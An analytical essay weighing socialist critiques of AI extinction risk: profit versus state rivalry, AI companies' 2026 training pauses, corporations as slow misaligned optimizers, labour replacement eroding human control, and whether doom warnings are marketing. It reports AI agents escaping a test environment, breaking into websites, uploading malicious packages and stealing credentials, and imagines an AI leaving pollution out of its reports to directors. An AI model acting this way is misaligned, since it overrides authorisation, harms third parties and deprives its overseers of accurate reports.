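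The Soviet Union had abolished private industry and still had terrible industrial accidents. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed more than sixty people. The weapons programme broke a treaty the Soviet government had signed. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. By 1983 Soviet reactor designers knew that lowering the control rods in Chernobyl-type reactors could briefly raise their power, but they had not corrected the fault when it helped destroy one of the reactors at Chernobyl in 1986.

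A socialist can answer that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship in a military contest with capitalist states, and that democratic ownership would be different. That may be so, but this answer shifts the blame from profit to unaccountable decision-making, of which profit is one cause. A Soviet ministry, like an AI company, made decisions whose harm fell mostly on other people, who had no way to refuse.

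Lovely told Robinson that capitalist competition had driven a lot of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was "just competition in general", which became scarier still between countries. He called the idea of AI as a clash of civilisations between the United States and China potentially the most dangerous idea of the century. I think a more accurate account than "capitalism versus humanity" would have to include both capitalism and competition in general.

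One way to divide the blame between commercial competition and rivalry between states is to compare how close the rivals are. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that stopped for half a year would therefore be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one. If Washington held all the American companies back together, they could wait perhaps a year before China caught up. By this measure, commercial competition accounts for the first few months of hurry, and rivalry between states accounts for the rest.

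The time China would need to catch up is not fixed, however. Lovely cited a 2023 article by Helen Toner and two other political scientists. Their Chinese interviewees said the country's language models were at least two to three years behind. The article argued that China relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so an American slowdown would probably slow China too. If that is still true, the American companies have more than a year to spare.

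Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states are connected. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that "we want America to lead", and warned that China might make faster progress if America slowed down. Lovely says both Altman and Amodei have used the contest with China to argue for building faster. A company that profits from speed has an obvious interest in persuading its government that speed is a matter of national security, which gives socialists a reason to treat profit as part of the explanation even when the race is between states.

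### What the companies did in 2026

Lovely's cover story agreed with The Atlantic's verdict on OpenAI's board crisis, that "the money always wins". Events in the second half of 2026 suggest that it doesn't always win.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. Days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about what the model might do without permission.

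OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", a claim that is hard to judge from outside. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the company was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the chips this frees to serve customers.

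On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first. A sceptic commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training other models and would have had a gap anyway. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside the company would blow the whistle if the pause were fake.

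Even a sincere delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep finding improvements during the delay, and the new model will benefit from them.

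A less striking promise in the same essay could have more effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Because the wait applies to every such model, it slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland supports the longer wait but believes that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require a deal with China.

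These estimates fit Lovely's argument rather well. The companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but those they have made on their own are small compared with what the forecasters think the danger requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei likewise wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse. He recommended coordination because it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

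Amodei thinks competition can also improve companies' behavior. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure makes the others copy it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, the other companies nearly always become more interested. The idea has some outside support, since Anthropic agreed in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But recruits can reward only the practices they can see, and a practice that would make a company lose its lead is much less attractive to copy than one that only requires giving evaluators office space and system access.

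OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen each limit only after showing that safeguards are sufficient. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Lovely, who criticizes OpenAI more than any other company, starts from the same premise that labs lose ground by holding back. Yet Altman and Brockman also praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

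An agreement like this is the usual way out of a race that nobody can safely quit on their own, provided each company can trust the others to comply. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check the labs' compliance, or what would happen to a lab that cheated. Until somebody settles those points, the limits depend on goodwill. A senior employee at an AI company told Lovely in 2024 that voluntary safety commitments would work well enough until the companies got very close to human-level AI, and would then fail because the incentive to be first was so strong.

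## What would AI add to a system that socialists already think is out of control?

Many socialists who hear about a machine that pursues one goal at everybody's expense think the corporation already fits that description. On this view, capitalism is the runaway superintelligence. The comparison is older than ChatGPT, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### Corporations as slow AI

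The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the comparison its best-known form in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation by covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this without considering whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave the same way. Their leaders are presumably capable of such reflection, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had imagined "a devil in their own image".

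Chiang thought the fear of AI was misplaced and that people should worry about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon instead. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him putting it more bluntly on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2021: "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He did not think the warnings were a trick, and pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from a distraction, was relaxed about AI. Nor was he calling for socialism, since he wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it completely.

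Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar case in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, which people invented some time between 1553 and 1844, the year British law began letting anyone register a company for a fee. He argued that whatever a company sells, its underlying goal is revenue, because without it the company goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. It keeps employees only while they do their jobs more efficiently than software. His grimmest example is the car industry, which he held responsible, along with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it, for about 1.25 million deaths a year. The writer Cory Doctorow agreed with both writers on the blog Boing Boing (2017), and said that tech bosses were projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses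 they nominally run.

The AI Objectives Institute, a research group that Brittney Gallagher and Peter Eckersley cofounded, built a research programme on the same idea. Lovely reports that the institute treats both capitalism and AI as misaligned optimizers, systems that pursue a measured goal at the expense of what people care about. For example, a company measures its profit but not the state of the river behind its factory, so it pollutes the river.

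The institute's founders did not conclude that markets should be abolished. Eckersley wrote that they were trying hard to avoid a political agenda of their own. They thought a government correcting a market could also pick the wrong target. British hospitals, for example, once had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some, without any pressure from shareholders, left patients waiting outside in ambulances so that the clock wouldn't start. *The problem with the word alignment* (Grietzer, 2024) sets out the institute's later statement of purpose, which is to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing.

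### Two conclusions from one comparison

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted most of Chiang's comparison but rejected the conclusion Chiang drew from it. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He also argued that what billionaires are repressing can't explain the origin of the theory of dangerous superintelligence, because it came from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and the billionaires took it up later.

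Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. One also argued that amoral companies chasing money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so making society less ruthless about profit would itself reduce the danger. Lovely took a very similar position in Jacobin six years later.

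Alexander was right about the logic, because corporations' bad behavior isn't evidence about whether engineers can build a superintelligence. Chiang addresses that question separately in a 2021 New Yorker essay. Olsen explains in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. A critic who wants to dismiss the extinction warning needs an argument of that kind, not just the likeness to capitalism.

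Lovely's left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He replied in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that this is "not exactly reassuring", because making a system that already pursues one goal ruthlessly more capable should make the results more extreme. His example of how the existing system behaves is ExxonMobil, which lied to the public about climate change after its scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the climate. Markus Anderljung, of the AI policy think tank GovAI, told Lovely that anyone worried about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run by AI systems "explicitly trained to maximize profit". Even Altman said in 2021 that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

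Socialists will find this argument hard to dismiss because it starts from something they already believe. But it conflates two dangers. In one, an AI does exactly what a profit-seeking company tells it. In the other, the AI has developed a goal that nobody gave it, and even the company can't control it. Anderljung's warning is about the first danger, while the risk of extinction comes mostly from the second.

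### What holds a corporation back

How much worse things could get depends on what restrains corporations now, which is mostly people. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon found other contractors, but Google's managers had learned that their staff could refuse. Staff often don't refuse, though. Alexander's example is Facebook, where everyone who works there knows that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

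Corporations are also slow. Boards meet a few times a year, and a company that wants more engineers has to wait for universities to train them. In a position paper that Lovely quotes, Bengio, Hinton and others point out that AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies.

Companies also depend on the law. The state registers them, enforces their contracts and limits what their shareholders can lose, and it can withdraw all of this. Governments tax companies, and injured people sue them. Competitors put many of them out of business. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500 share index had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017.

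These restraints help explain why capitalism has done so much harm without coming near to killing everyone. At Stross's figure of 1.25 million a year, road deaths would take about 6,400 years to equal the number of people now alive. Car companies also have an interest in keeping most people alive, because they need workers and customers. An AI that could do without both, and that acted too fast for courts to stop it, would lack the restraints as well as the interest.

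The comparison has another weakness. A market has no written goal that someone could edit. It consists of many people trading for their own reasons, and it can produce bad results that none of them wanted. A single machine with a single goal would be different. Critics therefore can't assume that dangerous AI would just be more capitalism, and Lovely can't use ExxonMobil's record as evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

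### The Obsoleting Machine

*Obsolete* is largely about the need for workers and what would follow if that need disappeared. Lovely thinks the term AGI makes people picture a new kind of mind, when they should be asking what AGI would do. He describes it as a machine that "doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself", and calls it the Obsoleting Machine.

Owners have always replaced some labour with equipment. A tractor does the work of many people with scythes, but somebody has to drive it, and drivers take about two decades to raise and educate. Lovely argues that this need for people has always limited how much labour owners could replace. With an Obsoleting Machine, an owner who wanted more labour could get it by buying chips and electricity. He calls the project an "inequality engine" because it would use enormous sums of capital to put other people out of work. He adds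 that the companies trained their systems on humanity's collective work without asking.

Wages would fall even for people who kept their jobs. If an AI system could do a day's work for $5, nobody doing the same work could charge much more than that, and a person who needs $80 a day for food and rent could not live on it. Economists would rightly point out that people may still find work in whatever machines are relatively worse at, but nothing guarantees that this work would pay $80 a day.

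Christopher Webb, a London critic, reviewed the book for Jacobin in September 2026. (One stored copy of the review carries Lovely's name, but Jacobin's author page credits Webb.) Webb admits that talk of a tiny group trying to make humanity obsolete may sound tendentious or even paranoid, but agrees with Lovely that the companies have been remarkably open about it. Webb calls building AGI an attempt "to turn capital into labor", which would free capital from depending on human workers. Webb thinks Lovely is mostly very successful at taking apart the arguments of the worriers, accelerationists and critics.

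Lovely discusses the political economy of AI, while Webb describes its effect on one worker, a friend who is a software engineer. The friend has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?", which colleagues now ask whenever a problem has held the team up for more than a few minutes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then produces an impressive solution. The friend still has a job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and he feels more or less interchangeable, which leaves him in a weak position to ask for a raise.

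### From lost wages to lost control

Unemployment is a long way from the end of the world, and the argument needs several steps to get from one to the other.

To begin with, AI could make strikes ineffective. Strikes work because an employer loses money when the staff stop working, and an employer who can run the workplace with software would avoid that loss.

Governments also depend on taxing work. Butterick notes that the United States got 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes in 2023. If AI put 30 percent of workers out of a job, that revenue would fall while spending on the unemployed jumped. The government could tax AI companies instead, but it might come to depend on them as some governments depend on oil. Governments funded by oil have less need to keep their citizens content.

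Butterick expects citizens who lose their economic relevance to lose their political relevance too. He quotes an unnamed AI chief executive as saying that democracy is premised on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Altman wrote in 2021 that "even more power will shift from labor to capital", and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. People who had lost their economic leverage would find it hard to make policy adapt.

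The owners themselves could then lose control. Competition would push companies to leave more decisions to AI, since a company that waited for human approval would be slower than one that didn't. Cotra told Lovely that a perfectly efficient market economy would have no people in it, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money". She thought that if things go well, it will be because people started with power and used it to shape the system around human values. On that view, reforms have to come while employers still need workers.

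| Step | Must the AI disobey its owners? | Must anyone die? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose the power to strike | No | No |
| Governments live off AI profits instead of wages | No | No |
| Most citizens lose political influence | No | No |
| Owners lose control of their AI systems | Yes, unless they give control away | No |
| AI systems take what people need to survive | Yes, or nobody is left giving orders | Yes |

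An obedient AI would be enough to take away most people's power. That outcome is also more likely than extinction by this route, because extinction requires every step. If each step has a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one has happened (an invented figure), citizens lose their influence in 34 percent of cases and everyone dies in 17 percent.

Replacing labour also has a more direct connection with extinction. An AI that killed everyone today would soon shut down, because people run the power stations and make the chips. Even a hostile system would therefore have a reason to keep many people alive. Robots and software able to do all of that work would remove that reason, because the AI could then survive without humans. Lovely makes a related point, that the tireless, inhuman abilities employers would love in a worker are the same ones that AI safety researchers fear.

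### A company with no people in it

Suppose a pesticide company's main plant is leaking solvent into a river, and repairing the leak would cost more than the likely fine.

In an ordinary company, plenty of people could stop this. An operator could shut a valve or ring a newspaper, and the union could call a strike. A manager might decide that the money wasn't worth it. The firm that supplies the solvent could refuse to deliver more, customers could boycott the product, neighbours could sue, and the government could close the plant.

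If software and robots replaced the staff, the managers could still order a repair, but nobody could strike, and nobody would call the newspaper unless the system's makers had designed it to report crimes. A company choosing between two systems would have an obvious reason to buy the one less likely to report them.

If AI replaces the managers too, the directors and shareholders are the only people left in the company. They have the legal authority to give any order, but they know only what the system reports, and it may make many thousands of decisions between board meetings. If training has rewarded the system for profit, and bad news about the river leads to expensive repairs, the system may start leaving the river out of its reports. Directors who find out can stop the leak if the system obeys them, but they also make money from the leak.

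Next, the suppliers, banks and shippers automate. A human supplier might have qualms about selling solvent to a firm that was poisoning a river, but a supplier's AI told to increase sales would probably keep delivering it. If the customers are mostly automated farms, a boycott also becomes unlikely.

The neighbours and the government remain. A court could fine the company, an inspector could close it, and the electricity supplier could cut it off. One pesticide maker could hardly resist all that, so a single company without people isn't much of a threat to humanity. But if most companies were like this one, closing them would cut off the food, power and medicine that everyone relied on, and the government would lose its tax income. Lovely had this difficulty in mind when he compared unplugging a powerful AI to unplugging the stock exchange.

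Governments rely on soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused orders. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators, then mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Automated weapons would make such refusals rarer because they would not mutiny out of sympathy with a crowd. Lovely cites an October 2023 New Scientist report that Ukraine had become the first to use lethal autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

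The AI in this example could follow its instructions perfectly throughout. If it ever stopped following them, the operators, managers and suppliers who might have noticed would have left years earlier.

### Would replacement be complete?

Many socialists doubt that workers are about to become obsolete. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) places the current talk in a long history of employers claiming that human labour was losing its value in order to weaken workers. Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* takes the danger of job losses seriously, but notes that AI companies make their money by promising to replace labour and "need us to believe it". Billboards in San Francisco tell employers to "STOP HIRING HUMANS", according to Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026). Companies also need to persuade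 investors that they will keep growing. Doctorow told Salon (2026) that once a company has saturated its market and stopped growing, investors revalue its shares at a tiny fraction of the old price.

If machines replace most workers but not all, those who remain may even gain power. Suppose 1,000 people run a plant that takes in $1 million a day. A strike costs the owner $1,000 a day in lost sales for each striker. If machines replace 900 of them and the plant still can't run without the other 100, a strike costs $10,000 a day for each striker. Something similar happened at the ports. Container shipping wiped out most dock jobs in the last century, yet in October 2024 a three-day strike by about 45,000 American dockworkers won an offer of a 62 percent raise over six years.

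The 900 who lost their jobs would not share in this, and some of them might be willing to replace the strikers. A machine can also shift power towards owners without doing everything. Butterick retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester, which only well-capitalised growers could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The machine doesn't have to work especially well. Butterick describes a technology company that laid off 40 percent of its staff in early 2026, citing AI, and saw its shares rise nearly 25 percent before it was clear whether the AI could do those people's work.

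The best objection to Lovely's argument about power is still that AI might replace only some workers, because the argument depends on workers losing the power to stop production. As long as some group of people can stop it, they can bargain and can also interrupt an AI that has gone wrong.

### Who would buy the products?

In the 1950s Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, liked to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford plant. A manager asked how he was going to collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the manager was going to get them to buy Fords. If nobody earns a wage, companies have no customers, so it seems capitalists could never afford to replace every worker.

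But no single company has to care about this. Suppose a firm pays $100 million a year in wages and its workers spend 1 percent of that on the firm's own products. If it sacks them all, it saves $100 million, less the cost of the AI, and loses $1 million in sales. The other $99 million of lost spending falls on other businesses. Every company can reason the same way until the whole economy is short of customers. That shortage would hurt capitalists as a class, but it wouldn't help the people already out of work.

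Sales could also move to other buyers. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the richest tenth of American earners already did about half of all consumer spending. Companies also sell to one another. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that as people grew poorer, factories would turn to goods that AIs need, such as hardware. This is speculative, but it shows that an economy could keep running with very few human shoppers.

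Some Marxists have a deeper version of the objection. For Marx, only human labour creates new value, and machines just pass on the value that went into making them, so a fully automated economy would produce no profit. Even if that is right, the owners would still have the machines and everything the machines made, and everyone else would depend on the owners for those goods.

A government could solve the problem of missing buyers by taxing the owners and giving everyone an income. In a radio interview about his cover story, Lovely predicted that AGI would leave fewer jobs and more production, and said that who gets the surplus is a political question. At the time, OpenAI was promising to pass any returns above 100 times an investment to its nonprofit, and he pointed out that nothing would force the company to share them with the world. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.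 People can live comfortably on an income that someone else chooses to give them, but they depend on the giver not changing their mind.

### Obsolescence is not death

Societies don't kill retired people, even though they do no paid work. In the United States, retired people vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, which suggests that people can keep political power after they stop being economically useful. However, they live among working people who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows how pensioners would fare in a country where nobody worked.

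Horses are a less comforting precedent. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after engines had taken over their work. The species survived because some people like horses. Owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, though nobody had set out to get rid of them. Unlike horses, humans can see this coming and organise against it.

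Butterick says literal extinction is like a lightning strike, while the slow loss of a democratic way of life is like a cancer. He notes that even in the story of the machine that turns the world into paperclips, life would become miserable long before the last person died. Jacobin has since made a similar distinction by changing "existential risks" to "major threats" in its summary of Webb's review.

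People who had permanently lost their political power would still be alive. Extinction would also require the AI systems running the economy to have goals incompatible with human survival, or to be indifferent to it. Replacing human labour would give these systems the means to kill everyone, but whether they did would depend on their alignment.

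## Is the extinction warning a sales pitch?

Oil and tobacco companies spent decades hiding what their products did to people, whereas some AI companies tell the public that their product might kill everybody. Many critics on the left think this warning is a kind of advertising. If the critics are right, the industry has fooled Lovely and Phillips into publicizing it for free.

### Where the charge comes from

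Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong" to describe a fault he saw in his fellow critics of technology. He thought academics and journalists were repeating companies' claims about new technology, only with dread instead of wonder. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary that presents social media as able to steer people's minds, which is roughly what the platforms tell advertisers. A viewer may come away hating Facebook but believing that its advertisements work, and in that sense the criticism "feeds" hype. It also "feeds on" hype, because critics get a bigger audience when the technology they criticize seems world-changing.

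Later users of the word blamed the companies instead of the critics. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, introduced the idea that a technology could ruin us all as something people tell you "when they're selling something".

Seymour, writing in Jacobin, begins with how the extinction warning can help the people who build AI raise money. If a machine could destroy the world, the argument goes, it must be the most important machine ever made, and so it deserves what the magazine's summary calls "unprecedented investment". Warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that the technology is very capable, whereas warning about climate change doesn't imply that petrol is a good product.

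The danger also gives careful people a reason to build AI. "The risk is the justification", Seymour writes, because if conscientious people don't develop the technology, worse people will. He traces this argument to 2015, when such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

Finally, the warnings can benefit the company without anyone lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. A researcher who sincerely thinks the fate of the species depends on doing this work well will put in long hours and tell the public how much is at stake, and the company gains from both. This is a better argument than Seymour's post on X, which, as Phillips quotes it, called the warnings "a PR game", because that would require someone to be knowingly insincere.

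In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna more bluntly try to debunk talk of existential risk as a scam, since they regard the software as elaborate autocomplete that invents citations. They group together the people who promise paradise and the people who predict doom, because both say a godlike machine is on its way. Their account of motive depends on their view of the technology. If the machine can't do what people fear, something other than the evidence has to explain why its makers talk as though it could.

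Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, from December 2025, looks for that explanation in finance. The essay opens with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in 2023 that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype". Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail. If a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty start-ups and nineteen go bust, the twentieth has to return $200 million for the fund to break even, so a founder who offers to double the money is no use to it. A founder who can claim even a 1 percent chance of building a $10 trillion company is offering something worth $100 billion on paper. Lovely's small-chance argument also multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous result, which may be partly why the same people in San Francisco find both stories persuasive.

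Someone who calls the warning a sales pitch could mean that it brings in money, that the people giving it don't believe it, or that it is false. The dispute in Jacobin tends to treat these separate claims as one. A fire extinguisher salesman who tells you that your building could burn down is making money from a true warning that he very likely believes.

### Does the warning bring in money?

Yudkowsky had nothing to sell, yet his extinction warning still drew people and money into the AI industry. The best evidence comes from Lovely's own cover story. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get crucial early funding from the investor Peter Thiel and had played a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI. Lovely's explanation is that a generation of programmers grew up on Yudkowsky's blog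 posts, and more of them absorbed the idea that AGI would be the most important thing ever than the idea that it would be very hard to survive.

Warnings about lesser dangers have also been good publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers around the world covered it as a machine too dangerous to release. Five months later Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, and in November OpenAI released the full model. The scare plainly didn't deter Microsoft, though nobody can show that it helped attract the investment.

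On the other hand, when AI companies ask for money, they mostly talk about automating work and outpacing competitors, which they can do without mentioning extinction. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Cory Doctorow's description of their promise to investors, which is that your boss will fire you, keep half of your salary and give the other half to the AI company. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch published extracts from an Anthropic fundraising document. They were about automating large parts of the economy and getting too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

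Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is not a socialist, accuses the companies of "doom trolling". *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist. Newport means to show that the AI companies are behaving absurdly. But the comparison also weakens Seymour's argument, because such a warning would reduce Ford's truck sales.

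Danger does sell some products. Arms manufacturers advertise how destructive their missiles are, and governments pay extra for it, but no government would pay extra for a missile that might turn back on the country that fired it. The extinction warning includes two claims, that AI will be enormously powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it, and only the first helps sell the product. Seymour could reply that the second makes the first more believable, since people tend to trust an admission more than a boast. That might persuade an investor who has never thought about AI, but it's less clear why it would persuade a bank deciding whether to give the system access to its accounts.

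Share prices are a rough test of whether the warnings are a sales pitch. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down, and on Monday 14 September the Nasdaq share index fell 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Natasha Lennard, who thinks the warnings are suspiciously convenient, acknowledged the fall in AI stocks the same day. The fall is only weak evidence against the charge, because it covers just a few days and slower development would mean lower revenue even if nobody feared extinction.

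Anthropic's share sale is better evidence for Seymour. In its prospectus in October 2026, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing for Meta's own IPO. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes a "deeply values-driven organization" that exists in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and the company presented the sale as a step towards reducing them. This closely matches Seymour's "responsible" builder, and it appears in a document written to sell shares. But the danger helps Anthropic here by setting it apart from its competitors, which doesn't show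 that the industry as a whole gains when people are frightened of AI.

### Who signs, and who lobbies

Lovely tested the charge against the industry as a whole by checking who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics, and he found no Meta executives and no employees of Amazon, Apple, IBM or any leading maker of AI hardware. The only signatory who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz of the software firm Asana, the Facebook cofounder who finances Open Philanthropy. Lovely asks why the heads of the big technology firms didn't sign if they wanted to spread the extinction story.

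The count is a good answer to anyone who thinks Big Tech invented the story, but it has gaps. Microsoft isn't on Lovely's list of absentees, and its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed. A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on outside investors in 2023, while Apple, Amazon and Meta could pay for AI out of their profits. If the warning were a way of attracting investors, we'd expect the companies that needed them to sign it. Google DeepMind doesn't fit this pattern, since Google funds it.

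Some of the industry's senior figures agreed with the critics, including Yann LeCun at Meta and Andrew Ng, who used to run AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. Both said big companies were promoting fear of extinction for commercial reasons. One version of this charge is that frightened politicians will pass rules so expensive that only the largest firms can comply, which economists call regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving its models away and a licensing system could have stopped it from doing so.

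Lovely's evidence on lobbying counts against regulatory capture as a complete explanation for the extinction warning. In May 2023 Altman implored Congress to regulate AI. That same month he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if its rules became too onerous, but quickly retracted the threat. Microsoft lobbied unsuccessfully to keep models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. In November Altman said that "current models are fine" and would need no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". OpenAI later opposed California's SB 1047. A company hoping to shut out smaller rivals would presumably have welcomed some of these rules.

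Deborah Raji, an AI ethics researcher, suggested a different motive to Lovely. If tech giants know they have to be the bad guy somehow, she said, they would prefer the harm "to be abstract and long-term in timeline". Lovely finds this far more plausible than the idea that companies want people to think their products might kill everyone. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI fits her suggestion. It required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any trained by then, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called such thresholds a "massive carveout".

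Raji's suggestion also fits what happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and brought in outside investigators, but according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), it was much less forthcoming about what came next. It acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki only after Reuters learned of it. Independent researchers found that the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code library, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed the attack but insisted the agents' actions were "benign". A firm trying to sell its product by making it sound terrifying would be unlikely to play down an attack like this.

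### Do the people giving it believe it?

Nobody can know for certain what Altman believes, but what people gave up, and what they said before there was any money in it, is evidence of their sincerity. Hinton left a senior job at Google. Coxon left Anthropic about seven weeks before the company published its prospectus. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before there was a chatbot to advertise. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, this time important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned, even approved, but Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which would be a strange thing to approve as publicity.

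Altman is the hardest case. When asked in January 2023 about the worst AI could do, he replied, "Lights out for all of us." In May, answering a similar question from senators under oath, he didn't mention extinction. By November, shortly before his board fired him, he was saying he didn't expect humanity to die out and that the future was "going to be great". Lovely called this change "convenient", since OpenAI was getting closer to profitability.

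If the warning helped sales, Altman should have repeated it more as OpenAI had more to sell. Instead he repeated it less, which counts against Seymour's first step but also makes Altman look less candid. The trend is less consistent than Lovely suggests, though. Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after that Senate hearing, and by September 2026, when OpenAI was far bigger than in 2023, he was warning about the danger again. His statements seem to vary with the audience at least as much as with the company's finances.

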